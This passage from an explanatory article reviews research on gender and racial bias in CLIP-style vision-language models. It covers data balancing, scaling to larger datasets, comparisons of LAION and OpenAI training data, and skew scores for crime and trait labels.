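Association bias fell when the researchers changed the training data, which supports a causal role for the data. But most of the bias remained for the most biased occupation. Errors in the automatic gender and occupation labels, or proxies missing from the list, could have left some of the link between gender and occupation intact. Balancing the counts also doesn't change how the pictures show men and women. The table may understate the potential effect of balancing, because the SigLIP test used the version with proxies, which had reduced association bias less.

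Balancing didn't significantly change the models' ability to recognize gender, so a loss of that ability doesn't explain why they became less biased. It made the original CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at matching images to captions, while the balanced SigLIP model did slightly better at both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough by itself. They studied only contrastive models, so it's uncertain how much a generator would change if its developers balanced both CLIP's training data and the generator's own. The small diffusion model trained on balanced pictures with biased word embeddings still showed a mild skew.

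### Adding more data

In theory, enlarging a dataset without changing its proportions does not dilute bias, though developers sometimes hope it will. Ten times as much data would leave CLIP's ideal scores unchanged and only reduce random errors.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) fits this prediction. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups, but it reduced neither the tendency to associate ImageNet pictures with "male" nor the association between gender and occupation. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, similarly found across 194 models that accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was more consistently related to the size and quality of the training data than to the size of the model.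 Better accuracy for every group does not necessarily stop a model from associating nurses with women.

Models trained on larger datasets may even learn additional stereotypes. Wolfe and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models, and only those trained on the largest dataset had humanlike associations between faces and traits that aren't visible, such as trustworthiness.

#### LAION-400M and LAION-2B

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the roughly 2 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. Each model classified every portrait in the Chicago Face Database as "human being" or one of the seven crime-related and non-human labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP.

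The effect of training on more data depended on the size of the model. In the large model, the probability of labeling a man "criminal" rose by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20 percent for Black men and 47 percent for Latino men. Hateful captions are slightly more common in the larger dataset, which might explain the increase in the large model but not the decrease in the smaller ones.

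The 14 models provide few independent comparisons, because only three of the designs have versions trained on both datasets, and several models are snapshots of the same training run, one pass over the data apart. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or models could reverse the results, and that differences in batch size and training time probably influenced them. The test may also overstate how often CLIP would label people in ordinary photographs as criminals, because captions seldom call anyone a "human being" and a frontal portrait with a neutral expression resembles a police photograph. These features of the test could raise the rate of the criminal label for everyone, but they wouldn't explain why Black and Latino people received it more often than white and Asian people.

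#### Size against source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also compared OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million private pairs, with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. They tested whether the models linked people of different groups to crime, to negative traits such as unfriendliness, and to a lack of agency. Their skew score is the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of another as criminal, the score is 0.5. The table averages their scores for the three tests:

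| Bias | Encoder | Photographs | OpenAI data, 400 million | LAION, 400 million | LAION, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Small | Faces | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Gender | Small | People in scenes | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gender | Large | Faces | 0.19 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Gender | Large | People in scenes | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Race | Small | Faces | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Race | Small | People in scenes | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
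| Race | Large | Faces | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Race | Large | People in scenes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.66 |

In Al Sahili and colleagues' figures, enlarging LAION increased gender skew in two of four comparisons and racial skew in three, although they conclude that it makes every bias worse. Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION mostly worsened gender fairness and reduced racial skew, but they state the reverse in their abstract.

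The broader claim that the source of the data matters more than its size holds best for gender in the large encoder. Switching from OpenAI's data to LAION raised that skew by 0.93 and 1.00, much more than adding LAION data did. For race, switching the source and adding data had effects of similar size. The crime test dominates these averages, and its scores are unstable because the models gave only 3 to 13 percent of the photographs a crime label. If the rate for one group is 4 percent and the rate for another falls from 3 to 2 percent, the score triples from 0.33 to 1.

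In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset was the main predictor of a model's biases. They compared existing models, so other differences in training could account for part of this pattern.
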